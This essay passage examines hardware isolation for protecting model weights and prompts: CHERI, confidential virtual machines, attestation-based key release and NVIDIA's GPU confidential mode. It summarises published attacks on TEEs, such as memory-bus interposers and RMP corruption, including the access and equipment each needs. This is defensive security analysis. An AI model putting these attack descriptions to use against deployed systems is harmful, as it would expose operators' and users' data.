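CHERI stops the program before many memory errors can leak data, so an attack that would have exposed secrets can instead make the system unavailable. CHERIoT can restart one compartment while the others keep running. When Amar and colleagues deliberately crashed the network code on a 33 MHz test device, the compartment restarted in 0.27 seconds, but the application took another 12 seconds to reconnect to its server. An attacker who can trigger the fault repeatedly can keep the device restarting.

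Little CHERI hardware is available for servers. Arm built Morello, a prototype server processor, for research. The processor company Codasip has a RISC-V design, and SCI Semiconductor planned to sell CHERIoT chips from 2025. The CHERI Alliance, which promotes the technology, notes alongside Eftimakis's *AI has compressed the attack timeline* that most earlier research used simulators and FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire for testing).

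The alliance also maintains CHERI-seL4, which adds CHERI's limits inside each of seL4's address spaces. Almatary (2025) announced the release on the seL4 mailing list in July 2025. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI-seL4 and CHERI-Microkit released* calls it an experimental prototype that the seL4 Foundation has not endorsed. CHERI-seL4 runs on a simulator, a Codasip processor and two FPGA designs. The University of Cambridge also lists Morello as a supported platform and says the changes to seL4 are minimal so that they are easier to verify. CHERI-seL4 is a modified kernel, so seL4's existing proofs do not automatically apply to it.

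### Extending capabilities to accelerators

A processor with CHERI can check only its own memory accesses. Accelerators access memory through DMA and do not support tags. An accelerator with unrestricted access could overwrite the bounds of a stored capability without clearing its tag, which would let a program on the main processor access memory it should not. Morello avoids this by preventing accelerators from writing valid capabilities, but an accelerator could still read or damage other data.

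Cheng and colleagues designed CapChecker, a hardware unit between the accelerators and main memory. Before a task starts, the trusted driver copies the capabilities for the task's buffers into CapChecker's table, which the accelerator cannot access. Each DMA request includes the task number and the buffer it is for. CapChecker looks up the matching capability and blocks the request if it exceeds the capability's bounds or permissions. It also clears the tag on anything the accelerator writes, so the accelerator cannot forge capabilities.

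An accelerator must be able to reach every address in a buffer it uses, but any other address it can reach as a result is excess access. An IOMMU grants access in whole pages, so with 4,096-byte pages, a 100-byte buffer exposes at least 3,996 other bytes. CapChecker limits access to little more than the buffer itself.

CapChecker can also need fewer entries than an IOMMU. In one test, eight copies of a matrix multiplier used 24 buffers of 16,384 bytes each. An IOMMU with 4,096-byte pages needs four entries per buffer, or 96 in total, while CapChecker needs 24. The difference grows with the size of the matrices, although larger pages would reduce it.

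How precisely CapChecker can restrict memory access depends on the accelerator. If each buffer has its own hardware port, the port identifies which buffer a request is for. If all requests use one port, the driver puts the buffer's number in the top eight bits of the address, and a malicious task may be able to change those bits. The task could then use one of its own buffers in place of another, but it could not reach another task's memory.

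Across 19 benchmark programs, CapChecker slowed accelerators by 1.4% on average and added about 15% to the circuit area. One very short program took 30% longer. None of these tests used a GPU. Cheng and colleagues excluded GPUs and Google's TPUs because those chips manage memory while they run, and CapChecker requires the buffers to be known in advance. They argue that their model fits some AI chips that leave memory management to the main processor, such as those made by Cerebras. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, 2026) still listed dynamic memory management as future work.

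Another approach puts capabilities inside the GPU. A large GPU runs hundreds of thousands of threads, each with its own registers, so doubling the size of every pointer could double the register storage. Naylor, Joannou and colleagues (2026), in *CHERI-SIMT*, found that the threads in a group mostly use capabilities with the same bounds and permissions. Storing these once per group cut the extra register storage from 103% to 14%, and they forecast that compiler changes could reduce it to 7%. Programs ran 1.6% slower on average and needed no changes to their source code. Rust versions of the same programs, which check bounds in software, ran 34% slower.

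The prototype has only one processing unit, while a commercial GPU has many (128 in one NVIDIA design), so the overhead for a whole chip is uncertain. The bounds also protect only against code running on the GPU, not against a driver or firmware that can grant capabilities for all of the GPU's memory.

### Taking access back

Revoking access is harder with capabilities than with access lists. An operator can delete a name from an access list, but the holder of a capability may have copied it many times. Miller, Yee and Shapiro describe a standard solution. Alice gives Bob a capability for a small program that forwards his requests to a file, rather than a capability for the file itself. She can switch the forwarder off at any time, and all of Bob's copies stop working.

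CHERI cannot use a forwarder for every pointer without slowing each memory access. *Capability Revocation and Indirection* (wahern, 2025), a reader's comment on LWN, explains that a CHERI system instead has to search memory for all capabilities that point to a freed object and invalidate them. The search can run while programs continue and can skip data without a valid tag.

CHERIoT makes freed memory inaccessible immediately. The allocator marks the memory as freed, and whenever code loads a capability for marked memory, the processor clears the capability's tag. Separate hardware searches memory for these capabilities in the background, and the allocator waits for a full search before it reuses the space. Searching 1 MB takes about 1.5 milliseconds on a 250 MHz chip. At that rate, searching 512 GB would take about 13 minutes. An inference server would take much less time because its memory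 is faster and mostly holds weights, which contain no capabilities. Still, hardware that works for a small device would need a different design at that scale.

### Misusing a legitimate right

Capabilities do not stop a component from misusing access it needs. A model server has to read the weights to answer prompts, so an attacker who controls it can read them too. The server's owner can make its capability for the weights read-only and move the code that parses prompts into another compartment, but some code must still have access to both the weights and the prompts.

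Metzger and colleagues describe a kernel in which every pointer is a capability, so a malicious GPU driver cannot forge a pointer to arbitrary memory. But when a program calls the driver, the driver can follow genuine capabilities to the record of which user is running the program, and change that user to root. The kernel's designers never intended its internal interfaces to resist other kernel code.

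Metzger and colleagues therefore moved most of the driver out of the kernel and gave control of the GPU's page tables to a separate component. With the driver in an ordinary process, computing tasks took 7.9% longer on average. When the driver shared an address space with the programs it served, with CHERI isolating it from them, the average slowdown fell to 6%, though one task took 37% longer. The test used a small Arm GPU on Morello, so the slowdown on a data-centre GPU could be quite different.

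The boundaries between compartments can also have flaws. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) reports that malicious code can bypass compartments on both systems. Its authors attribute the problem to the difficulty of building secure compartments in real software, rather than to a lack of suitable hardware features. A hardware fault could also defeat these hardware features. If Rowhammer flipped a bit in the bounds of a stored capability, for example, the tag would still mark the capability as valid.

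### Who holds the first capability

Since every capability derives from another, some code must start with access to everything. CHERIoT gives this access only to the loader, which runs once, takes no input except the firmware image, and then disappears. Whoever can sign a new firmware image can still decide what every compartment can access after the next restart.

Larger systems are less strict because they start and stop programs all the time. Cheng and colleagues assume that the kernel and the driver are trustworthy, and their design lets the operating system keep the original capability for as long as the machine runs. The kernel remains a single point of failure for the whole machine. On a rented server, the operator's software would hold the original capability, so CHERI could protect customers from one another but not from the operator.

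## Keeping the host out of memory with confidential computing

Confidential computing runs a workload in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area designed to stop the host's software from reading or altering the workload's memory. The hypervisor still allocates memory and processor time to the workload. If the hardware works as intended, the TCB for confidentiality no longer includes the host's kernel, its hypervisor or their administrators.

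Even when confidential computing keeps the host out of memory, the host stays in the trusted computing base for availability. *Rethinking the confidential cloud through a unified low-level abstraction for composable isolation* (Ghosn, Qian and colleagues, 2025) treats this as inherent in the cloud, where the provider can always switch the machine off.

Intel's SGX, an early TEE, protects selected parts of a program, and developers had to write software specially for it. Intel's newer TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) each protect a whole virtual machine, known as a confidential virtual machine. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains that these do not require custom software. However, their TCB is larger than SGX's, according to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey by Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026). The guest kernel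 is inside the protected area, so an attacker who compromises it can still read everything there.

The table below shows how the TCB for the secrecy of model weights changes on the inference server described earlier. It leaves out the GPU, which needs its own protection.

| Component | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Model server and guest kernel | In the TCB | In the TCB |
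| Hypervisor, host kernel and host firmware | In | Out |
| Operator's remote administrators | In | Out |
| People with physical access | In | In, for attacks that the vendor excludes |
| Processor and its security firmware | In | In |
| Manufacturer's attestation keys | Out | In |
| Server that releases the key to the weights | Not needed | In |

### How the hardware protects memory

SEV-SNP encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a key. According to AMD's SEV-SNP white paper, the hardware generates this key at random and holds it in registers that software cannot read directly. If a hypervisor maps one of the virtual machine's pages for itself, it reads only encrypted data.

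Encryption alone would still let the hypervisor rearrange memory. It could swap two pages or put back an old copy of one, and the virtual machine would carry on with the wrong data. SEV-SNP therefore keeps a Reverse Map Table (RMP), which records the owner of each physical page and the address at which the owner uses it. Suppose that virtual machine *i* uses address *x*, and that the hypervisor's second-stage table *h* maps *x* to the physical page *h*(*x*). The processor allows the access only if

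RMP[*h*(*x*)] = (*i*, *x*)

The hypervisor still chooses *h*, but if it points *x* at the wrong page, the check fails and the processor stops the access. The processor also blocks the hypervisor from writing to any page that the table assigns to a confidential virtual machine.

### From start-up to the key for the weights

The host loads the customer's software, so the customer needs evidence that it loaded the right software. In a measured start-up, each component computes a hash of the next one before running it. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the input changes. The hardware combines these hashes into a running measurement:

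*m*ₖ = H(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

Here *c*ₖ is the *k*th component, *m*ₖ is the measurement after that component, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two values. Software can add to the measurement but cannot remove an earlier entry. Malicious software can still start, but the final measurement will not match the one the customer expects.

Attestation is signed evidence of a machine's hardware and the firmware and software it is running. The attestation report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, whether debugging is on, and a short field that the virtual machine fills in itself. A certificate from the manufacturer links the signature to a genuine processor.

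A model's owner can use attestation to decide which machines may decrypt the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, gives a reference design that works roughly as follows:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and stores them with the cloud provider. A key server holds the decryption key.
2. The host starts the confidential virtual machine, and the hardware measures it.
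3. A loader program inside the virtual machine generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. It requests an attestation report that includes the public key.
4. The loader sends the report to the key server. The message passes through the host, which can drop it but cannot change it without invalidating the signature.
5. The key server checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved loaders. It should also reject outdated firmware and any machine with debugging on.
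6. The key server encrypts the weights' key with the loader's public key and sends it back. The host cannot read the reply, because only the loader has the private key.
7. The loader decrypts the weights in protected memory.

The signed report must include the public key. Otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine report from an uncompromised machine, attach his own public key, and receive the decryption key for the weights.

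The key server is a single point of failure for the secrecy of the weights. If the same cloud provider runs it, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. Owners can run the key server on their own machines, but then they must build and defend it. They can also put it inside a TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. RAND's two highest security levels for model weights are meant to withstand theft by states, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic read them as effectively requiring this.

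The list of approved loaders also needs maintenance. If the key server still accepts an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that loader, receive the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw.

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. The owner of the weights, the cloud provider and the user each need to know that the loader doesn't leak their data to the others. But whichever of them builds the loader could add a backdoor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend publishing the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the code and get an identical file.

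### The new privileged cores

When the hypervisor no longer controls protected memory, another component must. On AMD's chips, the security processor, which AMD calls the secure processor, does much of this work. It sets up the RMP, manages the virtual machines' keys and signs attestation reports.

Intel's TDX module is a program, signed by Intel, that runs on the main processor cores in a mode the hypervisor cannot enter. The hypervisor must go through the module to change the page tables for protected memory, much as AWS's hypervisor must go through the Nitro Isolation Engine. In Arm's design, a realm management monitor does a similar job, and more privileged firmware beneath it controls which physical pages the monitor and its virtual machines can use. Arm licenses its designs to other companies, so a customer may have to trust a chip maker's firmware as well as Arm's architecture.

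A corrupted secure processor, TDX module or realm manager could expose every confidential virtual machine on its server. Someone with the manufacturer's firmware-signing key could make many servers accept malicious firmware, and someone with its certificate-signing key could pass off an ordinary computer as a protected one.

### What AI companies say they can no longer read

Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a design in which most of the inference server handles only encrypted data. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and decrypts prompts and weights just before passing them to the accelerator. The loader accepts only programs that Anthropic's build server has signed, after several engineers have reviewed the code. Engineers can then change the rest of the inference server often without putting the data's confidentiality at risk.

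The design leaves more in the TCB than its name suggests. A separate server decrypts each prompt before the inference server receives it, so the decrypting server stays in the TCB for users' data. When Anthropic published the design in June 2025, the features for sharing encrypted host memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so the company planned to rely on its compute providers to secure the hypervisor and the building. Anthropic presented the work as early research and did not say that it was running the design in production.

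Apple makes a stronger claim for Private Cloud Compute, that nobody except the user can access the data in a request, not even Apple staff with administrative access. The servers have no remote login for administrators and do not keep a user's data after answering. Apple keeps the operating system in the TCB and publishes its builds for inspection, whereas TDX and SEV-SNP aim to exclude the host's software. Apple also designs the chips, writes the operating system and runs the service, so a user who distrusts Apple cannot rely on an independent company for any of these layers.

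Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, runs its models in confidential virtual machines. Its *Security Model* lists Cohere itself, the cloud provider, the load balancer, and the software that creates the virtual machines as untrusted. Customers can audit the open-source software inside the virtual machines, but some of the platform's low-level firmware is closed-source.

| Design or service | Who or what it excludes, according to the operator | What the user still has to trust |
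|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design | Inference software outside the loader | The loader, the server that first decrypts prompts, the key server, and the compute provider's hypervisor and building |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Everyone but the user, including Apple's administrators | Apple's chips, operating system and signing keys |
| Cohere | Cohere and the cloud provider | The processor's maker, closed firmware, and the published software in the virtual machine |

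The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that AI developers have their own reason to adopt these designs. If the weights are readable only inside the protected area, a thief has to break the same protections that secure users' prompts. But a single flaw in those protections can then expose both the weights and the prompts.

### Flaws that the manufacturer can patch

Several attacks published in 2025 and 2026 need only software on the host. They require control of the hypervisor, which a dishonest operator has and an outsider might gain through an escape like PwnEscape. A TEE is supposed to protect against attackers with this control.

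*RMPocalypse* (2025), by Benedict Schlüter and Shweta Shinde of ETH Zürich, exploits a gap in how AMD's processors set up the RMP. Once set up, the RMP protects its own memory. While the secure processor was creating the table, a temporary barrier was meant to block all other writes, but it did not cover writes waiting in the main processor's cache, which could reach the table after the barrier lifted. Changing eight bytes was enough to compromise the whole table. The attack worked every time and let the researchers read and change protected memory, turn on debugging and forge attestation.

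Three later attacks from ETH Zürich exploit the secure processor's dependence on the chip's internal network, which carries requests to memory. The host's software, including the hypervisor that the secure processor is meant to restrain, can change some of the routes. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirects requests, which causes the secure processor to report wrongly that it has set up the protections. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) uses rerouting to make the secure processor write values the attacker chooses, which the paper calls a confused deputy attack. *Mior* (2026) sends the secure processor's reads and writes to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory.

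Other flaws are in the main processor. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) reports that a malicious host could shift a protected virtual machine's stack pointer, which marks where a running program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. Without decrypting the memory, researchers at CISPA, a German research centre, recovered a private key from one faulty signature. *SKYFALL* describes a leak from the processor's cache, where data is unencrypted so the processor can use it.

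AMD can fix these flaws with new firmware or microcode, the low-level code that controls parts of the processor. Attestation also helps customers check that a fix is installed, which they could not do for PwnEscape. After Google's researchers found a way to load malicious microcode, AMD released an update that a confidential virtual machine can verify is present. AMD's processors derive their attestation keys partly from the firmware versions, so an unpatched machine shouldn't be able to sign as a patched one, even if its host can forge the measurement, unless the attacker has extracted the secret used to derive those keys.

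A key server can refuse any machine without the latest fix, but the service then stops until the operator installs it. For *Mior*, The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD dated one firmware fix 12 August and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December. The researchers published the attack in November, so a customer who insisted on the complete fix would have had no machine to use for several weeks.

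### Physical attacks that the manufacturers exclude

TEEs also encrypt memory so that someone who taps the memory chips sees only scrambled data. Early versions of SGX, on personal computers, added checks against tampering and old data, but they covered at most 512 MB. To protect up to 1 TB on servers, Intel adopted simpler encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Write this as

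*C* = E(*a*, *d*)

where *a* is the address, *d* is the data, and E includes the secret key. If an attacker sees the same *C* twice at one address, the data there was the same both times. If he puts an old *C* back, the processor decrypts it correctly and gets the old data. The attacker needs neither the key nor a mathematical flaw in the encryption.

Researchers have exploited both weaknesses with an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory requests on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. Intel acknowledges that this gives an attacker arbitrary access to SGX-protected memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack also compromises SEV-SNP. KU Leuven says that Intel and AMD had released software fixes for the team's earlier BadRAM attack, but that the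 underlying hardware was still vulnerable.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer servers with DDR5 memory. On a fully updated machine, they recorded encrypted memory traffic while Intel's attestation software signed a report, then worked out the private key by matching repeated values against a table. With the key, they could sign reports for software running on any unprotected computer. They also made an unprotected AI workload pass NVIDIA's GPU attestation by presenting evidence from a different machine. On AMD's latest processors, they extracted signing keys from a confidential virtual machine, despite a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 reported for an earlier attack of this kind.

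Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail also requires control of the host's kernel, and says the attack takes three minutes. Those conditions rule out a remote criminal but are a modest obstacle for the operator, who already has kernel control and physical access to the machines.

Researchers disclosed the DDRop attack in September 2026. It discards some writes so that the processor keeps reading old data. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the attack gave full control of virtual machines under Intel TDX and had a more limited effect on AMD SEV-SNP.

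| Attack | Attacker's access | Equipment | What failed | Manufacturer's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RMPocalypse* | Hypervisor | None | AMD confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Fixes, according to The Hacker News (2025) |
| StackWarp | Privileged control of the host | None | AMD integrity, which then exposed secrets | Microcode in July and October 2025 |
| *FABRICKED* | Host software | None | AMD confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Firmware fixes |
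| *Mior* | Hypervisor and startup firmware | None | AMD confidentiality, integrity and attestation | Fixes from August 2026 |
| *SKYFALL* | Hypervisor | None | AMD confidentiality | Fixes from August 2026 |
| Battering RAM | Limited physical access | Under €50 | Intel SGX confidentiality and integrity; SEV-SNP also affected | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Physical access and host kernel | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation; Intel and AMD confidentiality | Out of scope |
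| DDRop | Brief physical access and host software | Under $200 | Freshness of memory, with full control under TDX | Intel and AMD: outside their threat models |

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel declined to issue a vulnerability number for Battering RAM for the same reason, although an optional integrity mode on its recent server processors offers some protection against it. Chuang and colleagues say Intel told them that a microcode update cannot change the encryption hardware, so replacing it will take new processors.

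Manufacturers sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. In December 2025 AMD released a firmware update to defend against a physical attack that could let an attacker run code on the secure processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside the threat model and the update as an extra layer of defence.

### One stolen key can affect other machines

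A thief who extracts an attestation key does not need physical access to the victim's server. He can buy a genuine Intel server, extract its key at home, and use it to falsely attest that an unprotected computer is protected. A key server that accepts any up-to-date Intel processor could then send that computer the decryption key for the weights.

Suppose, for illustration, that each processor has a one in 100,000 chance of losing its key to an attacker in a given year, independently of the others. If a key server accepts any of a million processors, about ten of their keys would leak that year, and the chance of at least one leak is over 99.99%. If it accepts only 500 processors in known data centres, the chance is about 0.5%. Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun to check a processor's location or accept only listed processors. Intel suggests that operators use platforms'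 certificates to identify the ones they control.

A related weakness affects the connection between a user and a TEE. In July 2026 Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues showed that an attacker could divert a connection meant for a genuine server to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* lists Meta's Private Processing, which handles AI requests from WhatsApp, among the affected systems. The user's device verified which software the server was running but not which machine would receive the data.

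### Does confidential computing reduce trust or move it?

Supporters say confidential computing reduces the number of parties a customer has to trust. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that even the infrastructure's operator cannot read or alter the data. Critics answer that the customer now has to trust firmware that outsiders can't fully inspect and a single manufacturer, a dependence that Asad and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency have questioned whether confidential computing can make European customers independent of foreign suppliers.

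The manufacturer was already in the TCB, since a malicious processor could always read its own memory, though the critics are right that confidential computing makes the manufacturer essential. Attestation adds the manufacturer's signing keys to the TCB, but removing the hypervisor takes out much more code. The manufacturer usually has no access to the machine, so to steal data through malicious firmware it would probably need someone to install the firmware and collect the result. An operator who wanted to do the same would need the manufacturer's keys. Dividing power this way is an improvement as long as the hardware has no flaw that lets the operator act alone. Attacks on AMD's secure processor exposed several such flaws.

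The benefit also depends on who is attacking. Suppose an outsider has a 2% chance of corrupting the host in a given year, and a 20% chance of then finding a usable flaw in the TEE. If those chances are independent, the TEE cuts the outsider's chance of reaching the data from 2% to 0.4%. A dishonest operator already controls the host, so the operator's chance is 20% using software alone, and far higher with an interposer and a few minutes of physical access to the server. Confidential computing therefore adds good protection against attackers who come in through the host's software, but much less against a determined operator.

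Intel publishes the TDX module's source code, and AMD has published some of its secure processor's firmware, but the hardware and microcode beneath them are still closed. Publishing source code also did not prevent the flaws in how AMD's components work together.

Most deployments also leave out of their threat model any leaks through timing and other side effects that the host can observe. *TDXRay* (2026) points out that application developers must then find and prevent these leaks themselves, but lack practical tools to do so.

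### When isolation mechanisms pile up

A TEE keeps the host out of its memory but doesn't protect against untrustworthy software running inside it. Ghosn and colleagues describe a language model service that needs several boundaries. SEV-SNP protects the virtual machine from the hypervisor. Inside the virtual machine, a monitor protects users' private keys from the guest kernel, and the gVisor sandbox stops the model's software from leaking prompts.

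Each mechanism protects against one threat and adds its own trusted code. The overall guarantee depends on all of them, so its TCB is the union of their TCBs. Attestation also gets harder, because no single report covers every boundary. A customer might verify that the virtual machine is genuine without learning whether the sandbox inside it can send prompts elsewhere.

Ghosn and colleagues propose replacing the stack with one small monitor, Tyche. It runs at the highest privilege level and divides the machine into domains, each holding capabilities for its memory. A domain can create a smaller domain inside itself and give it memory by aliasing or carving. Aliasing lets both domains use the region. Carving transfers the region to the new domain, and the parent loses access until it takes the memory back, when Tyche can erase the contents.

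Memory is exclusive only if every step from the original region was a carve. Tyche's attestation report can therefore list which regions a domain shares and with which other domains. In one test, the cloud provider's hypervisor, a user's virtual machine and a model's software each had their own domain. The model's owner could confirm that the weights would go into exclusive memory, and the user could confirm that the model's software could communicate only with the user's virtual machine. The service ran about 2% slower than on ordinary Linux.

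Tyche is a research prototype, and it is a single point of failure for every boundary it enforces. It works on ordinary processors because it relies on page tables and the IOMMU instead of memory encryption. Someone who taps the memory chips could therefore read the weights directly, without having to match ciphertexts as in TEE.fail.

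## Limiting what GPUs, drivers and firmware can reach

A confidential virtual machine keeps the host out of main memory, but a large model usually runs in GPU memory, which the driver and the GPU's firmware control. Keeping the weights secret also requires limiting what the driver and firmware can reach.

Least privilege is harder to apply to a GPU than to most devices. The weights have to be unencrypted in GPU memory while the GPU uses them. The driver is also very large. In *SoK*, a survey presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Wang, Huang and colleagues counted 1.4 million lines of code in NVIDIA's kernel driver and 5 million in AMD's. Beneath the driver, small processors on the chip run firmware that outsiders mostly cannot inspect. When a model is too large for one GPU, fast links such as NVIDIA's NVLink let several GPUs read and write one another's memory.

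A GPU driver has some access it does not need. It has to decide where the weights go, but it does not have to read them. Wang and colleagues note that accelerator software can allocate memory and manage work while the memory's contents stay encrypted. The GPU's firmware is harder to restrict because something on the chip has to handle the decrypted data.

### The GPU System Processor

On recent NVIDIA GPUs, the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor with its own firmware, does much of the management. It initialises the GPU, allocates its resources and exchanges messages only with the kernel driver. NVIDIA has published little about how it works, so Gu and colleagues added monitoring code to the open-source parts of the driver and compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents.

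Researchers recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and protected GPU memory during the life of one virtual machine. To read, the driver sends the GSP a request, and the GSP encrypts the data and copies it to a buffer in main memory. To write, the driver leaves encrypted data in the buffer, and the GSP decrypts it into GPU memory. The GSP therefore handles the protected data unencrypted.

This shows that the GSP can read and write protected memory at the driver's request, but not that it can reach every address. The Linux documentation that describes near-total access to the chip is about NVIDIA's older Falcon controllers. But no limit has been published for the GSP, so a cautious owner should assume that corrupted GSP firmware could read all the weights on its GPU.

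The GSP also has a large attack surface. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command that the driver can send it. A customer who rents a whole GPU would gain little by attacking the GSP, because they already control everything on the GPU. The risk is greater if customers share the GPU, or if corrupted GSP firmware can reach other GPUs over NVLink.

### Three places to put control

Wang and colleagues examined 51 designs for accelerator TEEs, which extend the protection of a trusted execution environment to a GPU or another accelerator. They sorted the designs by the location of the component that controls access. That location largely determines what an attacker gains by corrupting the component.

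| Class | Designs | What controls access | What its corruption exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host-type | 16 | Privileged software or firmware on the main processor | Work on every accelerator it protects, and usually the server's other protected programs |
| Accelerator-type | 31 | A controller in the accelerator, or in added hardware beside it | Data on that accelerator, or on all the accelerators behind a shared controller |
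| Mixed | 4 | One manager on the main processor and one on the accelerator | Processor side: protected programs and the data they exchange with the accelerator. Accelerator side: data on that accelerator |

A host-type design can protect existing GPUs, and engineers can fix flaws in it with a software update, but it adds code to components that already have extensive access. Wang and colleagues estimate that the secure monitor, which runs at the highest privilege level on Arm processors, has about 500,000 lines of code. They found four designs that add more than 1,000 lines to it, and they recommend moving such additions to less privileged components.

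An accelerator-type design confines the damage better, but it usually needs new hardware, which only the manufacturer can add to a GPU. NVIDIA's H100 is of this type. Its controller does not replace the CPU's TEE, so the owner of the weights has to trust both.

The mixed class includes the Intel, AMD and Arm versions of the TDISP standard. A manager on the main processor and another on the accelerator set up an encrypted connection, and the accelerator can then use a confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Splitting control this way limits what each manager can reach, but if the weights pass through both sides unencrypted, an attacker who corrupts either manager could expose them.

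The driver's location matters too. In 23 of the 51 designs, the driver runs inside the protected area, which stops the host from tampering with it but adds all its code to the customer's TCB. Another 19 protect the workload with a processor TEE but leave the driver outside it. That is safe only if something else checks the driver's work, because a driver that controls the GPU's page tables could map the weights into memory that an attacker can read.

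Many accelerators also lack attestation, a way to prove what they are running. Of the 44 devices used in these designs, 34 had none, and only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed complete mechanisms. Without attestation, a malicious host could send the weights to an imitation of the accelerator.

### NVIDIA's confidential computing mode

NVIDIA introduced its confidential computing mode with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The mode works together with a processor TEE such as SEV-SNP or TDX, and the GPU driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues traced how data travels:

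1. The driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, for different channels and directions.
2. Software in the virtual machine encrypts data and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of main memory that the host can also read.
3. Hardware on the GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory.
4. The GPU's compute engines work on the unencrypted data. Once an engine has used the protected region, the hardware blocks it from memory outside that region, so a malicious GPU program cannot simply copy the weights out.
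5. The GPU encrypts the results and returns them through a staging buffer.

Each channel also keeps a counter that changes with every message, so the check in step 3 fails if the host replays an old message.

In confidential mode, a firewall blocks the host from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. To test this firewall, Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. About 8% returned a value other than zero or an error with the mode off, compared with 1,042 positions, or 0.02%, with it on. NVIDIA has not said what every one of these 1,042 does, and the researchers asked it to explain why they need to stay readable.

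The researchers also found weaknesses in the messages between the driver and the GSP. The mode encrypts each command but leaves most of the information about it readable, including the pointers that track which messages each side has read. A malicious host can use this information to follow the driver's activity, and might make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers. Large transfers take measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal a transfer's size. None of these weaknesses gives the host the weights directly. But the researchers could not assess the transfers made by CUDA, the NVIDIA software that most AI programs use, because much of it is closed-source.

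The firmware on the GPU's management and security processors stays in the TCB, but NVIDIA has divided some of the privileges among them. Only the SEC2 security processor appears to be able to read the GPU's permanent identity key, so an attacker who compromised the GSP might read the weights but should not be able to copy that key.

The driver also stays in the TCB. Wang and colleagues found that only 9,612 of its lines, about 0.7%, deal with confidential computing, but a flaw in any of the other 1.4 million could give an attacker control of the guest kernel. The GPU would then accept the attacker's commands as legitimate.

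Before sending weights to the GPU, the customer's software can request an attestation report, which contains 64 measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings. The software compares these measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes, and uses an NVIDIA service to check whether the company has revoked any of the certificates involved. The company that makes the GPU and signs its firmware therefore also supplies the evidence that the firmware is genuine.

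### Several GPUs at once

Gu and colleagues had a server with eight H100s, but the confidential mode on their system supported only one GPU at a time. NVIDIA has since offered a mode for eight-GPU Hopper servers that assigns all the GPUs, and the switches connecting them, to one confidential virtual machine. This mode encrypts the connection to the main processor but not the NVLink traffic between the GPUs, so it relies on no other customer using those links and on nobody tapping them.

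NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can also encrypt NVLink traffic. This protects against someone who taps the link, but not against corrupted firmware on a GPU at either end, because that GPU has to decrypt the data to use it. Such firmware may also be able to read the memory of neighbouring GPUs, so limits on what each GPU may request over the link are still needed when it is encrypted.

### What the protection costs

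*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), a benchmark study, describes the performance penalty as minimal. One reason is that the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so computation inside the GPU avoids that overhead. Most of the extra work is in transfers to and from the main processor.

Language models often need few such transfers once they are running. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each has 140 GB of weights, which cross the link once, when the server loads them. A prompt of 2,000 tokens, stored as four-byte numbers, adds only 8 KB. The overhead would be higher for a service that often switches models or moves the KV cache between GPU memory and main memory.

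Leaving GPU memory unencrypted is a reasonable compromise for the H100 because its memory chips are in the same package as the processor, where they are hard to tap. Many other accelerators have separate memory chips on the circuit board, so they need encryption to resist physical attacks. Wang and colleagues simulated an AI accelerator whose memory encryption used different block sizes from the main processor's. Language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters had an overhead of 48% to 73% before the first token and 40% to 45% during the rest of the answer. These simulated figures do not describe NVIDIA's hardware, but they show how much encryption with mismatched block sizes could slow a model.

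### CRONUS: a small operating system for each accelerator

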